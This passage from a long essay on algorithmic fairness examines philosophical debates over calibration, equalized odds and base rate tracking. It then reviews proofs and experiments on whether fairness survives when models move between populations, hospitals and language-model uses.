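Hedden's claim is only about whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group, and leaves open whether a court or a bank uses the predictions unjustly. Hedden also admits that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and the rooms don't influence the coins. In practice, groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar spreads of risk too. Even so, a single fair case that violates the ten criteria is enough to show that they aren't necessary conditions for fairness.

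### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) objected that Hedden's example doesn't cover the most common kind of prediction about people. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a bank can't observe one applicant taking out a thousand loans, so it has to judge applicants by what other people with similar records did. Hertweck (2023), one of the four authors, restated the point in a summary with the same title. She accepts Hedden's reasoning but says it leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary for fairness in systems that learn from many people's data, such as machine learning.

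Fleisher answers by changing where the labels come from. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, and all coins in a batch have the same bias. The labels now record how earlier coins from the same batch landed. The predictions also have important consequences, because they allocate a scarce good that society has decided to distribute by lottery. Each person's score now depends on how other coins landed, and the two rooms have the same unequal error rates as before, but nothing seems to have become unfair.

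This answers the objection as stated, but the batches leave out a common source of real disparities. The evidence about the coins is equally good for both rooms, whereas real data are often sparser for one group. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that fewer women have held leadership positions, so there is less data on successful women and predictions about female applicants are less reliable. The coins show only that some gaps in error rates have innocent causes, and women could reasonably complain about a gap caused by this lack of data.

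### Calibrated and still unfair

Hedden argues for calibration because, without it, the same score would indicate different probabilities for people in different groups. But Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness, and probably not sufficient.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva showed in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) why calibration isn't sufficient for fairness. The example, which Fleisher recounts, uses redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to Black applicants by using their neighborhoods as a stand-in for race. A bank scores applicants by postcode alone in order to discriminate. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is still calibrated by race.

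Suppose 80 Black and 20 white people apply for loans from a poor postcode where 20% of borrowers default, and 20 Black and 80 white people apply from a rich postcode where 10% do. The bank scores applicants by their postcode's default rate and lends to anyone scoring below 15%, so it rejects everyone from the poor postcode. It ignores payment histories. In each postcode, half of each racial group has a clean history and a 5% risk of default. The other half has a 35% risk in the poor postcode and a 15% risk in the rich one. The bank therefore turns away 40 Black applicants with a 5% risk and lends to 40 white applicants with a 15% risk, yet its scores are correct on average for both races. A lender can thus stay calibrated while discarding information that would have helped the people it wants to exclude.

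Fleisher also describes a case in which calibration fails but nobody has a complaint. A city must decide which houses need lead paint removed, and Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes. Because removal is fairly cheap and a missed house could poison a child, the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. If 60% of Black homeowners' houses and 30% of white homeowners' houses contain lead, a score of 10 means twice the risk for a Black family. The score is miscalibrated, but every family gets the help it might need.

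Unlike the coin algorithm, the lead-paint program satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, because it flags every house. But it is not calibrated. Someone who thinks calibration is necessary could reply that a 10 for every house is a decision and not an estimate of risk. The city could compute calibrated risks, set its cutoff at zero, and treat the same houses. I find this reply persuasive, but it defends calibration only as a standard for estimates, and the scores that courts and banks use often serve as recommendations too.

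### One person, many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that made calibration attractive, which is that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. In examples like Hedden's, each person belongs to one group, defined by the room they are in. Real people belong to several groups at once, by race, age and sex, and a score can be calibrated for some of these groupings but not others.

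Hu illustrates this with people who all scored 8. The table shows the share of each group that has the predicted outcome, assuming the eight smallest groups are equally large.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone with a score of 8 | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

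At this score, the algorithm is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age combined, but it is badly miscalibrated by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 indicates a risk of 80% if a judge considers only her race or only her age, 67.5% if the judge considers only her sex, and 70% if the judge considers all three. Calibration by race doesn't determine which figure is right for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has been a difficulty in probability theory since John Venn wrote about it in the nineteenth century.

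Calibrating the score for every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor could achieve that. If an algorithm makes any mistakes, the people it got wrong form a group for which the score is miscalibrated. "Multicalibration" calibrates a score across a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that this can improve accuracy but denies that it guarantees that a score means the same thing for everyone. A judge who somehow knew the right reference class for each defendant could look up the risk directly and wouldn't need the guarantee.

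One could still claim that scores mean the same thing across groups on average. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an individual whose own score is misleading. The argument defeats a popular reason for ranking calibration above other metrics, but Hu allows that calibration might matter for other reasons. If a score of 7 corresponds to a 70% risk for white defendants and a 50% risk for Black defendants, a judge who reads every 7 as 70% will overestimate the risk of Black defendants as a group, whatever the right figure is for any one of them.

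### Base rate tracking

Eva proposed a different necessary condition, base rate tracking. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

If 20% of one group and 10% of another default on loans, their average risk scores should differ by 10 percentage points. A bank that gave them average risk scores of 35% and 10% would be exaggerating the difference.

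Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this condition is strictly weaker than calibration. If scores match actual frequencies within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the gap in average scores equals the gap in base rates. The converse fails because adding five points to everyone's score leaves the gap in averages unchanged but means the scores no longer match actual frequencies. They also proved that an algorithm can satisfy both equalized odds and even this weaker condition only in trivial cases.

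Eva supports the proposal with a car insurance example, which Hu reproduces. In it, the insurer scores drivers by credit record alone, and the four groups are equally large.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores are miscalibrated by age. A score of 5% overstates risk more for old drivers than for young ones, and a score of 10% does the reverse. These differences cancel out on average, since young and old drivers have the same average risk, 3.75%, and the same average score, 7.5%. The algorithm therefore satisfies base rate tracking. Eva concludes that it is fair to both age groups, and so calibration is unnecessary for fairness.

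Hu doubts that readers will share this intuition. Credit records predict accidents among old drivers but not among young ones, yet young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of young drivers with good credit. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from knowing that the algorithm is lenient to old drivers with bad credit. The disagreement shows a weakness in arguing from counterexamples, which prove little to someone who judges the case differently. Hu adds that philosophers in this debate often mean different things by calling an algorithm fair, such as fairness to groups, to individuals, or to individuals because of their group.

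The lead-paint program also counts against base rate tracking, because the city gives both groups the same average score despite their different risks. Fleisher mentions another case, in which a credit score overstates the risk of only those Black applicants whose risk is so low that they all get loans anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the broader objection that airports screen every passenger's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and many people regard that equal treatment as the essence of fairness. Base rate tracking would also fail to catch the redlining bank in the example above, because the bank's scores match the default rate in each postcode, so their averages match each racial group's base rate.

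### When a flag brings help

The philosopher Clinton Castro (2022) described a program that resembles COMPAS but provides a benefit. Officials have a limited number of vouchers for free anger-management counseling and give them to defendants at high risk of committing a violent offense while on bail. Men commit such offenses far more often than women. The program's risk score is accurate but imperfect, and it is calibrated by sex. As a result, harmless men are more likely than harmless women to be flagged as high risk. Fleisher, discussing the case, says that the false positive rates are unequal but the program seems perfectly fair. Wrongly flagged men get counseling they didn't need, and the vouchers protect potential victims, including women.

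Suppose Broward County had used the COMPAS scores in ProPublica's audit only to allocate such vouchers. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants would have received one unnecessarily. This would no longer look like an injury to Black defendants. If anyone could complain, it would be the white defendants who did reoffend, because 48% of them would have missed out on counseling, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

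This is good evidence for a conceptual version of the portability claim, because how the tool is used reverses the moral importance of the gap. In the earlier example, where one county texted the people it flagged and the other jailed them, the use changed only how harmful a false positive was.

Castro also varies the case to show that equal false positive rates are not sufficient for fairness. In the new version, developers lower the standard for calling a woman high risk until harmless women are flagged as often as harmless men. Castro objects that this burdens some women to make up for men's behavior.

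### Leveling down

Political philosophers have long pointed out that one way to make people equal is to harm those who are better off without helping anyone else, which they call leveling down. Requiring equal error rates can lead to this, because a developer can close a gap by raising the lower error rate instead of reducing the higher one.

A developer could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by flagging about 318 more white defendants who would not reoffend, but the 805 Black defendants wrongly flagged would remain flagged. The developer could instead lower the rate for Black defendants to 23%, which would spare about 384 people who would not reoffend but would probably also miss more people who would reoffend. Both changes close the gap, so a court that looked only at the gap would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

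A fairness constraint can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Fleisher describes cases in which developers equalize false positive rates by making a score less accurate for that group, which puts its members at greater risk of error. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly concludes that enforcing equalized odds with the method Hardt and colleagues devised often fails to produce the fair distribution of outcomes that motivated the metric, and sometimes harms the people it was meant to help.

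### Accurate estimates instead of equal rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who helped bring infra-marginality into this debate in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), object to parity metrics on statistical grounds. In the announcement of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel summarized their argument that requiring equal error rates, or forbidding an algorithm to use traits such as race, can harm the groups these rules were designed to protect. He added that calibration is generally desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions. Goel prefers to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and treat people with similar risks alike.

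The objection to ignoring race matters here because banning certain inputs might have seemed to capture fair procedure better than error rates do. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), by Goel and three colleagues, gives a medical example. When a model that ignores race puts Asian patients' diabetes risk at 1.15%, close to 2% of them actually have diabetes. A clinic that screened only patients with a predicted risk above, say, 1.5% would not screen them.

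In Hedden's simpler version, the coins have no labels, and every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. An algorithm that ignores the rooms has to give everyone the same score, which will be wrong for at least one room, so only an algorithm that uses the rooms can be calibrated for both. Hedden suggests giving up blindness to group membership if it conflicts with calibration.

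Goel's approach handles redlining well, where considering payment histories would have made the bank's scores more accurate. But treating similar risks alike requires someone to decide which facts make two people similar, which is the problem Hu raises. It also doesn't determine what a court should do with someone whose risk is 30%.

### The case for a single formal criterion

Hinsch argues that procedural fairness requires only one formal condition, equal predictive values. This means that positive predictions must be equally reliable in every group, and so must negative predictions. Hinsch rejects the common assumption that several conflicting fairness criteria are equally valid.

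The argument begins with what a decision maker knows. A bank knows which loan applicants it has flagged, but not which of them would repay. The false positive rate is calculated among people who would repay, and the bank can't yet identify them. The share of flags that are wrong is based on the evidence the bank has, because it is calculated among the people flagged. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can regard the false positive rate as his own chance of a false alarm, but the security staff can't take his word for it, and Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what other people know about themselves.

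Hinsch holds that equal predictive values cover only procedure, and that a just system must also meet two distributive requirements that no formula settles: the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and they must fit a just distribution across society. For example, a low credit rating after several changes of address may hurt a poor person far more than a well-paid professional, even if the score is equally reliable for both. Hinsch defends a formal criterion but, like Selbst and colleagues, holds that algorithms "in themselves" are neither fair nor unfair, and become so only as part of social practices.

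The coins are a problem for Hinsch, who doesn't discuss them. Heads predictions are right three quarters of the time in room A and three fifths of the time in room B, so the coin algorithm would be procedurally unfair under the criterion. People in room B do run a greater risk of a wrong prediction because their coins are harder to predict, but the algorithm has already used everything there is to know about those coins.

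Predictive values also depend on who applies. Suppose an employer's test passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their group. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in A and 200 in B. The employer hires everyone who passes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants hired | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 100 | 160 |
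| Share of hires who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

Equally qualified applicants have the same chance of being hired in both groups, yet hires from group B are much more likely to be mistakes. An outsider might conclude that the employer favors group B. To equalize the shares of mistaken hires, the employer would have to set a higher bar for group B, which would give its qualified members a worse chance than those in group A. *Appearing unfair in the wrong direction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and calls the share of mistaken hires a "terrible proxy" for fairness. Hinsch could reply that an employer who knows the base rates has better evidence than the test alone provides and should use it. That is sound advice for prediction, but many people would call it unfair to a qualified applicant from group B.

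Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) claim less for a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that fairness requires decision makers to care equally about each group, and they treat the ratio of false positives to false negatives only as a sign of whether this is so. In Broward County, COMPAS made about 1.5 false flags for every missed reoffender among Black defendants, compared with about 0.75 among white defendants. We would expect this difference if someone had cared less about wrongly suspecting Black defendants than white defendants.

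An unequal ratio doesn't prove unfairness, because the ratio also depends on how risk is spread within each group. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nobody cares more about either room. But Babic and Johnson King treat an unequal ratio only as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts can defeat. The labels on the coins are such facts, so Hedden's example doesn't refute their view.

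### Definitions, audits and constraints

Someone who still wants a definition of fairness could limit each metric to certain settings, requiring, say, equal false positive rates in bail hearings and calibration in lending. Fleisher replies that one can usually build a counterexample within the chosen setting. Suppose a school gives money to pupils who are likely to drop out, a case that other philosophers have used to argue for equal error rates. If the school directs more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs, the error rates will differ, but Fleisher considers the program fair. People who reject affirmative action won't accept this example, though they may accept one of the others.

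Together, the cases make it very hard to maintain that any familiar group fairness metric defines fairness. They don't prove that no formula could, because each case counts only against the criteria it violates or satisfies. They also count more strongly against some uses of the metrics than others. A developer who equalizes false positive rates between the two rooms has to make worse predictions about people who have done nothing to deserve them. An auditor who finds rates of 3/10 and 4/10 has harmed nobody and has a good reason to ask where the difference comes from. Hedden accepts that such a gap may be evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. In the rooms, the auditor could rule that out by reading the labels on the coins. A court has no such labels for its defendants, so its auditors would have to investigate how the score works and where its data came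 from.

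## Proofs and data experiments on whether fairness carries over

A fair model needs both statistical and normative transfer to stay fair when someone reuses it. Statistical transfer means that the rates its developers equalized stay equal among the new people. Normative transfer means that fairness still requires those rates to be equal. A model can have the first without the second, as when its false positive rates stay equal but a false positive leads to counseling in one program and detention in another. Selbst and colleagues predicted that reuse would "almost always" undo the fairness people wanted. Computer scientists have tested the statistical half of that prediction with proofs and by moving models between datasets.

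### Combining fair systems

A program that is fair on its own can produce unfair results when another program operates beside it. Suppose two employers each make offers to half the applicants in group A and half in group B. In group A, the two decisions are independent, so a quarter of applicants get no offer. In group B, both employers choose the same people, perhaps because they bought the same software, so half get no offer.

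| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offer from the first employer | 50% | 50% |
| Offer from the second employer | 50% | 50% |
| Offers from both | 25% | 50% |
| At least one offer | 75% | 50% |

Each employer satisfies demographic parity exactly, and the two groups receive the same number of offers, but group B's offers go to fewer people. This overlap hurts group B, whereas overlap between the résumé screen and the personality test helped applicants because they had to pass both.

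*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) works out when combinations of fair systems are themselves fair. It mainly uses individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose at hand to have similar chances. For example, if two students' qualifications differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale, their chances of admission to a college may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Suppose five colleges independently give one student a 10% chance and the other a 20% chance. Each college is fair, but the students' chances of getting into at least one are 41% and 67%, a difference of 26 points. The paper proves that fair decisions can combine into an unfair outcome like this under any nontrivial measure of similarity.

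They also found that if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of getting in somewhere, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least a 50% chance keeps the whole system fair. For example, if two students have chances of 50% and 60% at each of two colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 75% and 84%, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9.

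Group metrics can also raise a false alarm. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success per application. In the other group, half the members are certain to succeed and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have succeeded at least once. This gap between the groups appears even though individuals' chances have moved closer together. A classifier that gave everyone the same chance would avoid the gap, but it would ignore real differences in qualification.

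Programs with different purposes can interfere with each other too. For example, a web page might have room for only one advertisement. An employer bids to show a job ad to 80% of qualified people, regardless of sex. A seller of household goods bids to reach half of the women and a tenth of the men, and always outbids the employer. The job ad then reaches 40% of qualified women and 72% of qualified men. Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair bidders can produce unfair results like this under any rule for settling competing bids.

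The employer might respond by bidding more for women until the overall rates for women and men match. But if the seller mainly targets new mothers and bids high for them, the extra job ads go to other women. The system then satisfies the metric for sex while new mothers still don't see the ad. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data needed to detect this.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the platform first choose an advertiser at random and then apply that advertiser's rule. If it chooses each advertiser half the time, the job ad reaches 40% of qualified people of both sexes, which lowers the share for men without raising it for women. If it chooses the employer nine times in ten, the ad reaches 72% of both, but the seller gets fewer chances to show its ad. The proofs support the argument about the framing trap by showing that testing components separately can't establish whether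 the whole system is fair. They also point to what an auditor should measure instead, such as the share of people who get any offer. Collecting that figure may be hard when the employers are competitors.

### Which metrics survive a move

How a metric changes in a new place depends on what is different there. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, analyzed two kinds of change. In a label shift, a group's base rate changes, but the people who have the predicted property have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do those who lack it. For example, a disease might become more common without changing its symptoms. In a covariate shift, the mix of characteristics in the population changes, but people with the same characteristics are as likely to have the property as before.

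The example used to explain the conflict over COMPAS also shows the effect of a label shift. In that example, 60% of flags were correct in each group, although the base rate was 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose a developer moves the classifier to a town where group B's base rate is also 50%, and each group's error rates stay the same.

| Group B | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the property | 200 | 500 |
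| True cases caught (60%) | 120 | 300 |
| People who lack the property | 800 | 500 |
| False flags (10%) | 80 | 50 |
| All flags | 200 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 86% |

In group A, 60% of flags are still correct, so the classifier has lost predictive parity without any change to its code. The move has left the gap in false positive rates unchanged at 40% against 10%, and has narrowed the gap in selection rates from 30 percentage points to 15.

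Chen and colleagues showed that a label shift never changes how far a model is from equalized odds. The model sees only people's characteristics, and these stay the same among people with the same outcome. Calibration generally doesn't survive, for a reason that follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of the property at score s = (frequency of s among people with the property / frequency of s among people without it) × odds of the property in the group

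A label shift leaves the fraction in brackets alone and changes the last term, so the same score now indicates a different risk. Calibration by group in the looser sense, where a given score need only indicate the same risk in both groups, still holds if the odds change by the same factor in both. Once a group's base rate has changed, an imperfect score can't keep the same error rates at every cutoff and still indicate the same risks as before.

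A covariate shift has nearly the opposite effect. If people swap places between Hedden's two rooms, a coin labeled 0.6 still has a 60% chance of landing heads, so the scores stay calibrated while the error rates change. But the scores stay calibrated only because the labels capture everything relevant about the coins. The redlining bank's score of 20% for a poor postcode averaged people with clean payment histories, who had a 5% default rate, and the rest, who had a 35% default rate. In a city where three quarters of the Black applicants from such a postcode had clean histories, 12.5% of them would default. The bank's score would overstate their risk even though each kind of borrower defaulted at the same rate as before.

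| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relative sizes of the groups | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Base rates (label shift) | May fail | Survives | Survives if the odds change by the same factor in both groups |
| Mix of characteristics (covariate shift) | May fail | May fail | Survives if the score captures all relevant characteristics |

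When a metric doesn't survive exactly, a limit on the shift can still limit the damage. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the true positive rate (TPR, the share of true cases flagged), plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate (FPR). If the base rates of groups A and B change by at most b_A and b_B, it follows that

new gap in selection rates ≤ old gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

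In the new town, b_B is 0.3 and the difference between the two rates is 0.5, so the gap can grow by at most 15 points. It actually shrank by 15 points, which is consistent with the bound because the bound covers the worst case and ignores the direction of the change. The formula also shows a drawback of accuracy, because the better a model separates people with the property from people without it, the more its selection rates change when base rates change.

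For a covariate shift, Chen and colleagues proved that each group adds at most √(β(1 − β)V) to the gap. Here β is the group's old selection rate, and V measures how unevenly the mix of people has changed, as the variance of the ratio between how common each kind of person is in the new place and in the old one. Suppose a model selects half of a group in the old place. Half of the group's members there belong to kinds that are 1.5 times as common in the new place, and the rest belong to kinds that are half as common. V is then 0.25, and the bound is 25 points. The selection rate would rise by that full amount, from 50% to 75%, if the model selected exactly the kinds of people who had become more common.

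Using the bounds requires knowing in advance how different the new place could be. Chen and colleagues tested them on about 1.6 million census survey records, with models that predicted whether men and women earned more than $50,000. For moves between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only at some cutoffs. For changes over time, it overestimated the damage but had the right order of magnitude.

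Fairness may also have to carry over from faulty records to the truth about the same people. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) considered past decision makers who wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. Suppose the group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people, and 100 of the qualified people, chosen at random, were recorded as unqualified. A test passes 80% of the people who are actually qualified and 20% of those who are not.

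The test passes 320 of the 400 people still on record as qualified, so the records give the correct true positive rate of 80%. But it also passes 180 of the 600 on record as unqualified, so the false positive rate appears to be 30% when it is actually 20%. A developer who trusted the records would make the test harder for this group to pass, to fix a problem that didn't exist. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that demographic parity and equal true positive rates still hold under this kind of error, but equal false positive rates and equalized odds don't. Other errors, such as mistakes in measuring people's characteristics, leave a different set of metrics unaffected.

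### Moving models between American states

For years, researchers tested fairness methods largely on one dataset, UCI Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. In the survey, 88% of Black people and 89% of women did not. A standard model classified 85% of people correctly overall, but 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, mostly because "no" was usually the right answer for them. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than it had at $50,000. So conclusions about fairness methods drawn from UCI Adult might not carry over to other data.

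"Retiring Adult" introduced replacements for the UCI Adult dataset, built from newer census surveys covering all fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. In one experiment, the researchers trained an income model on one state, adjusted its cutoffs to satisfy demographic parity by race, and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap both varied substantially, and either could get better or worse. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state could violate it in another.

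A change of year mattered less than a change of place. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their racial gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness constraint. Chen and colleagues compared men and women within individual states and found that demographic parity could worsen over the same four years, so national averages may hide some local changes.

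Ding and colleagues also compared one national adjustment with separate adjustments for each state. Both nearly eliminated the national gap between white and Black people, which had been 17.7 percentage points without any constraint. The state models were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the national model. This supports local fitting, at least where each place has enough data.

### Medical models in new clinics and hospitals

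Many hospitals can't build their own models, so doctors have practical reasons to want portable ones. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, then tested the model on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05% on the US data to 12.86% on the Colombian data.

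Equal accuracy for young and old patients was presumably as desirable in Colombia as in the United States, so this was a failure of statistical transfer. Schrouff and colleagues looked for its cause by testing which parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, and some medical conditions were more common among them than among American patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed, even for patients with the same condition. Because several things had changed at once, the data met none of the assumptions under which fairness provably transfers.

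A second experiment used data from one Boston hospital. The model used a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on data from general units (17,641 patients) and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7% in both places, but an auditor who reported only that figure would miss that the model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac ones.

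They then adjusted the model to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. This almost eliminated the violation there and cut the accuracy gap from 7% to 0.8%. But it made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where the violation rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap grew to 11.4%.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients: by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. For each combination, they tried six training methods, some designed to reduce group gaps, with many settings. They measured how often the models missed an illness, the error most likely to harm a patient, and then repeated the measurements on images from California, Maryland, Spain and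 Vietnam.

In Boston, several methods closed large fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models that were fairest there were also the fairest elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, a common finding, fairness between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with fairness elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, compared by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, the correlation was negative in 5 and only weakly positive in 3 more. Overall accuracy carried over well every time.

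One model was trained on the California images to recognize X-rays with nothing wrong. In California, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representation of the images revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps on outside data than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. This was the average result across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping.

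The side effects of fairness constraints also vary between datasets. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models with penalties for differences between groups, using 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient grouping. The penalties made predictions within groups worse in almost all combinations, but their effect on fairness in calibration varied. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method will have the same effects there as it had at another hospital.

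Taken at face value, these results don't support "almost always". Fairness on the original dataset predicted fairness on a new one well in about half of the combinations Yang and colleagues tested, and Ding and colleagues found that gaps could shrink as well as grow. But a developer couldn't have known in advance which moves would go well. The experiments also only partly test the portability trap, because the researchers moved models between datasets rather than between working institutions. The figures wouldn't show, for example, whether doctors at a second hospital ignored the model or overruled it for some patients.

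### Language models

General-purpose language models are an extreme case of portability, since the same model may screen résumés and edit emails. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argued that nobody can make such a model fair in general under group fairness metrics. An auditor can measure base rates and error rates for a risk score used in one county because it applies to a definite population, but a model trained on a large collection of text has no such population. Its developers also don't know all the ways people will use it. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, adds that the metrics need clear classes to count, which a paragraph of generated text doesn't provide.

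Removing information about people's groups wouldn't help. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If developers delete the country, the sentence no longer implies that she could speak the language in Brazil. Removing information for one use can also make the model worse for another. A bank may want a model to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs it to consider whether a patient could be pregnant. Many products also pass one model's output to another model, which brings back the problem of composition.

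"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop it mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties. The argument also allows for local audits. If a court asked a language model to predict rearrest, an auditor could fill in the four cells of the confusion matrix for that court's defendants, whatever text the model had learned from. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) goes beyond auditing and imposes group fairness on closed language models by adjusting their outputs. Anthis and colleagues rule out only a certificate of fairness that covers every use, and they recommend evaluations for specific uses instead.

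Tests of language models have often assumed that fairness means treating groups identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. Ignoring them is sensible when deciding whether to approve a loan, but it is a mistake when a synagogue is hiring a director, because American law lets the synagogue prefer Jewish candidates. An employer that bans headwear may also have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

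Wang and colleagues wrote eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Their measure of "difference awareness" is the share of correct answers in the first half:

difference awareness = correct answers / all questions where the groups should be distinguished

A model that guessed among the three possible answers would score one third. A model that always answered that there was no difference would score zero, although it could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks. A second measure penalizes models for drawing distinctions where they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make difference awareness worse.

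This is good evidence that a rule suited to lending can be wrong elsewhere. Four of the eight benchmarks test facts, such as what the law allows, but the other four rest on moral views that many people reject. In one question, the approved answer is that there should be a greater effort to increase the share of management analysts who are Black, which an opponent of affirmative action would consider wrong. Wang and colleagues say that users can choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and advise against averaging the scores.

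These scores may understate the models' ability to recognize differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the task into those two steps improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. This fits the explanation, although asking about differences first also hints that they might matter.

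### Retesting at each site

One response is to retest a model wherever it is installed. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and Yang and colleagues want hospitals to keep monitoring results for each group. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of how these systems perform across clinical settings, also calls local testing essential. It found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, when tested on outside data.

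Retesting deals with much of the problem of statistical transfer. A hospital that had checked the skin model on Colombian patients would have seen the gap between age groups and could have rejected or refitted the model. Small samples make retesting harder. The Colombian data included only 128 women over 65, spread across many skin conditions, so an estimate for any one condition would have been very uncertain. Retesting one program at a time also misses the effects of composition. The two employers could audit their software every month and always find equal selection rates, even though half of group B never got an offer.

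Normative transfer is harder to test. If the county that texts flagged defendants lent its software to the one that jails them, a retest would find the same error rates and wouldn't reveal a problem. The groups being compared may also need to change. Only two of the six X-ray datasets, those from Boston and Stanford, recorded patients' race, so Yang and colleagues couldn't check whether a racial gap found in Boston also existed in Spain or Vietnam. Schrouff and colleagues accept that different metrics may be relevant in different places.

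In a more ambitious retest, each site could choose its own groups and metric before measuring anything. People there would have to decide what a flag leads to, which mistakes do the most harm and whether local records can be trusted. Surveys in other countries may help by showing whether people want the same things from an algorithm, but they can't replace these local decisions. The new site could reuse the code that computes the gaps, but it would have to work out for itself which gaps were unfair.

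## Trials and field studies of algorithms in use

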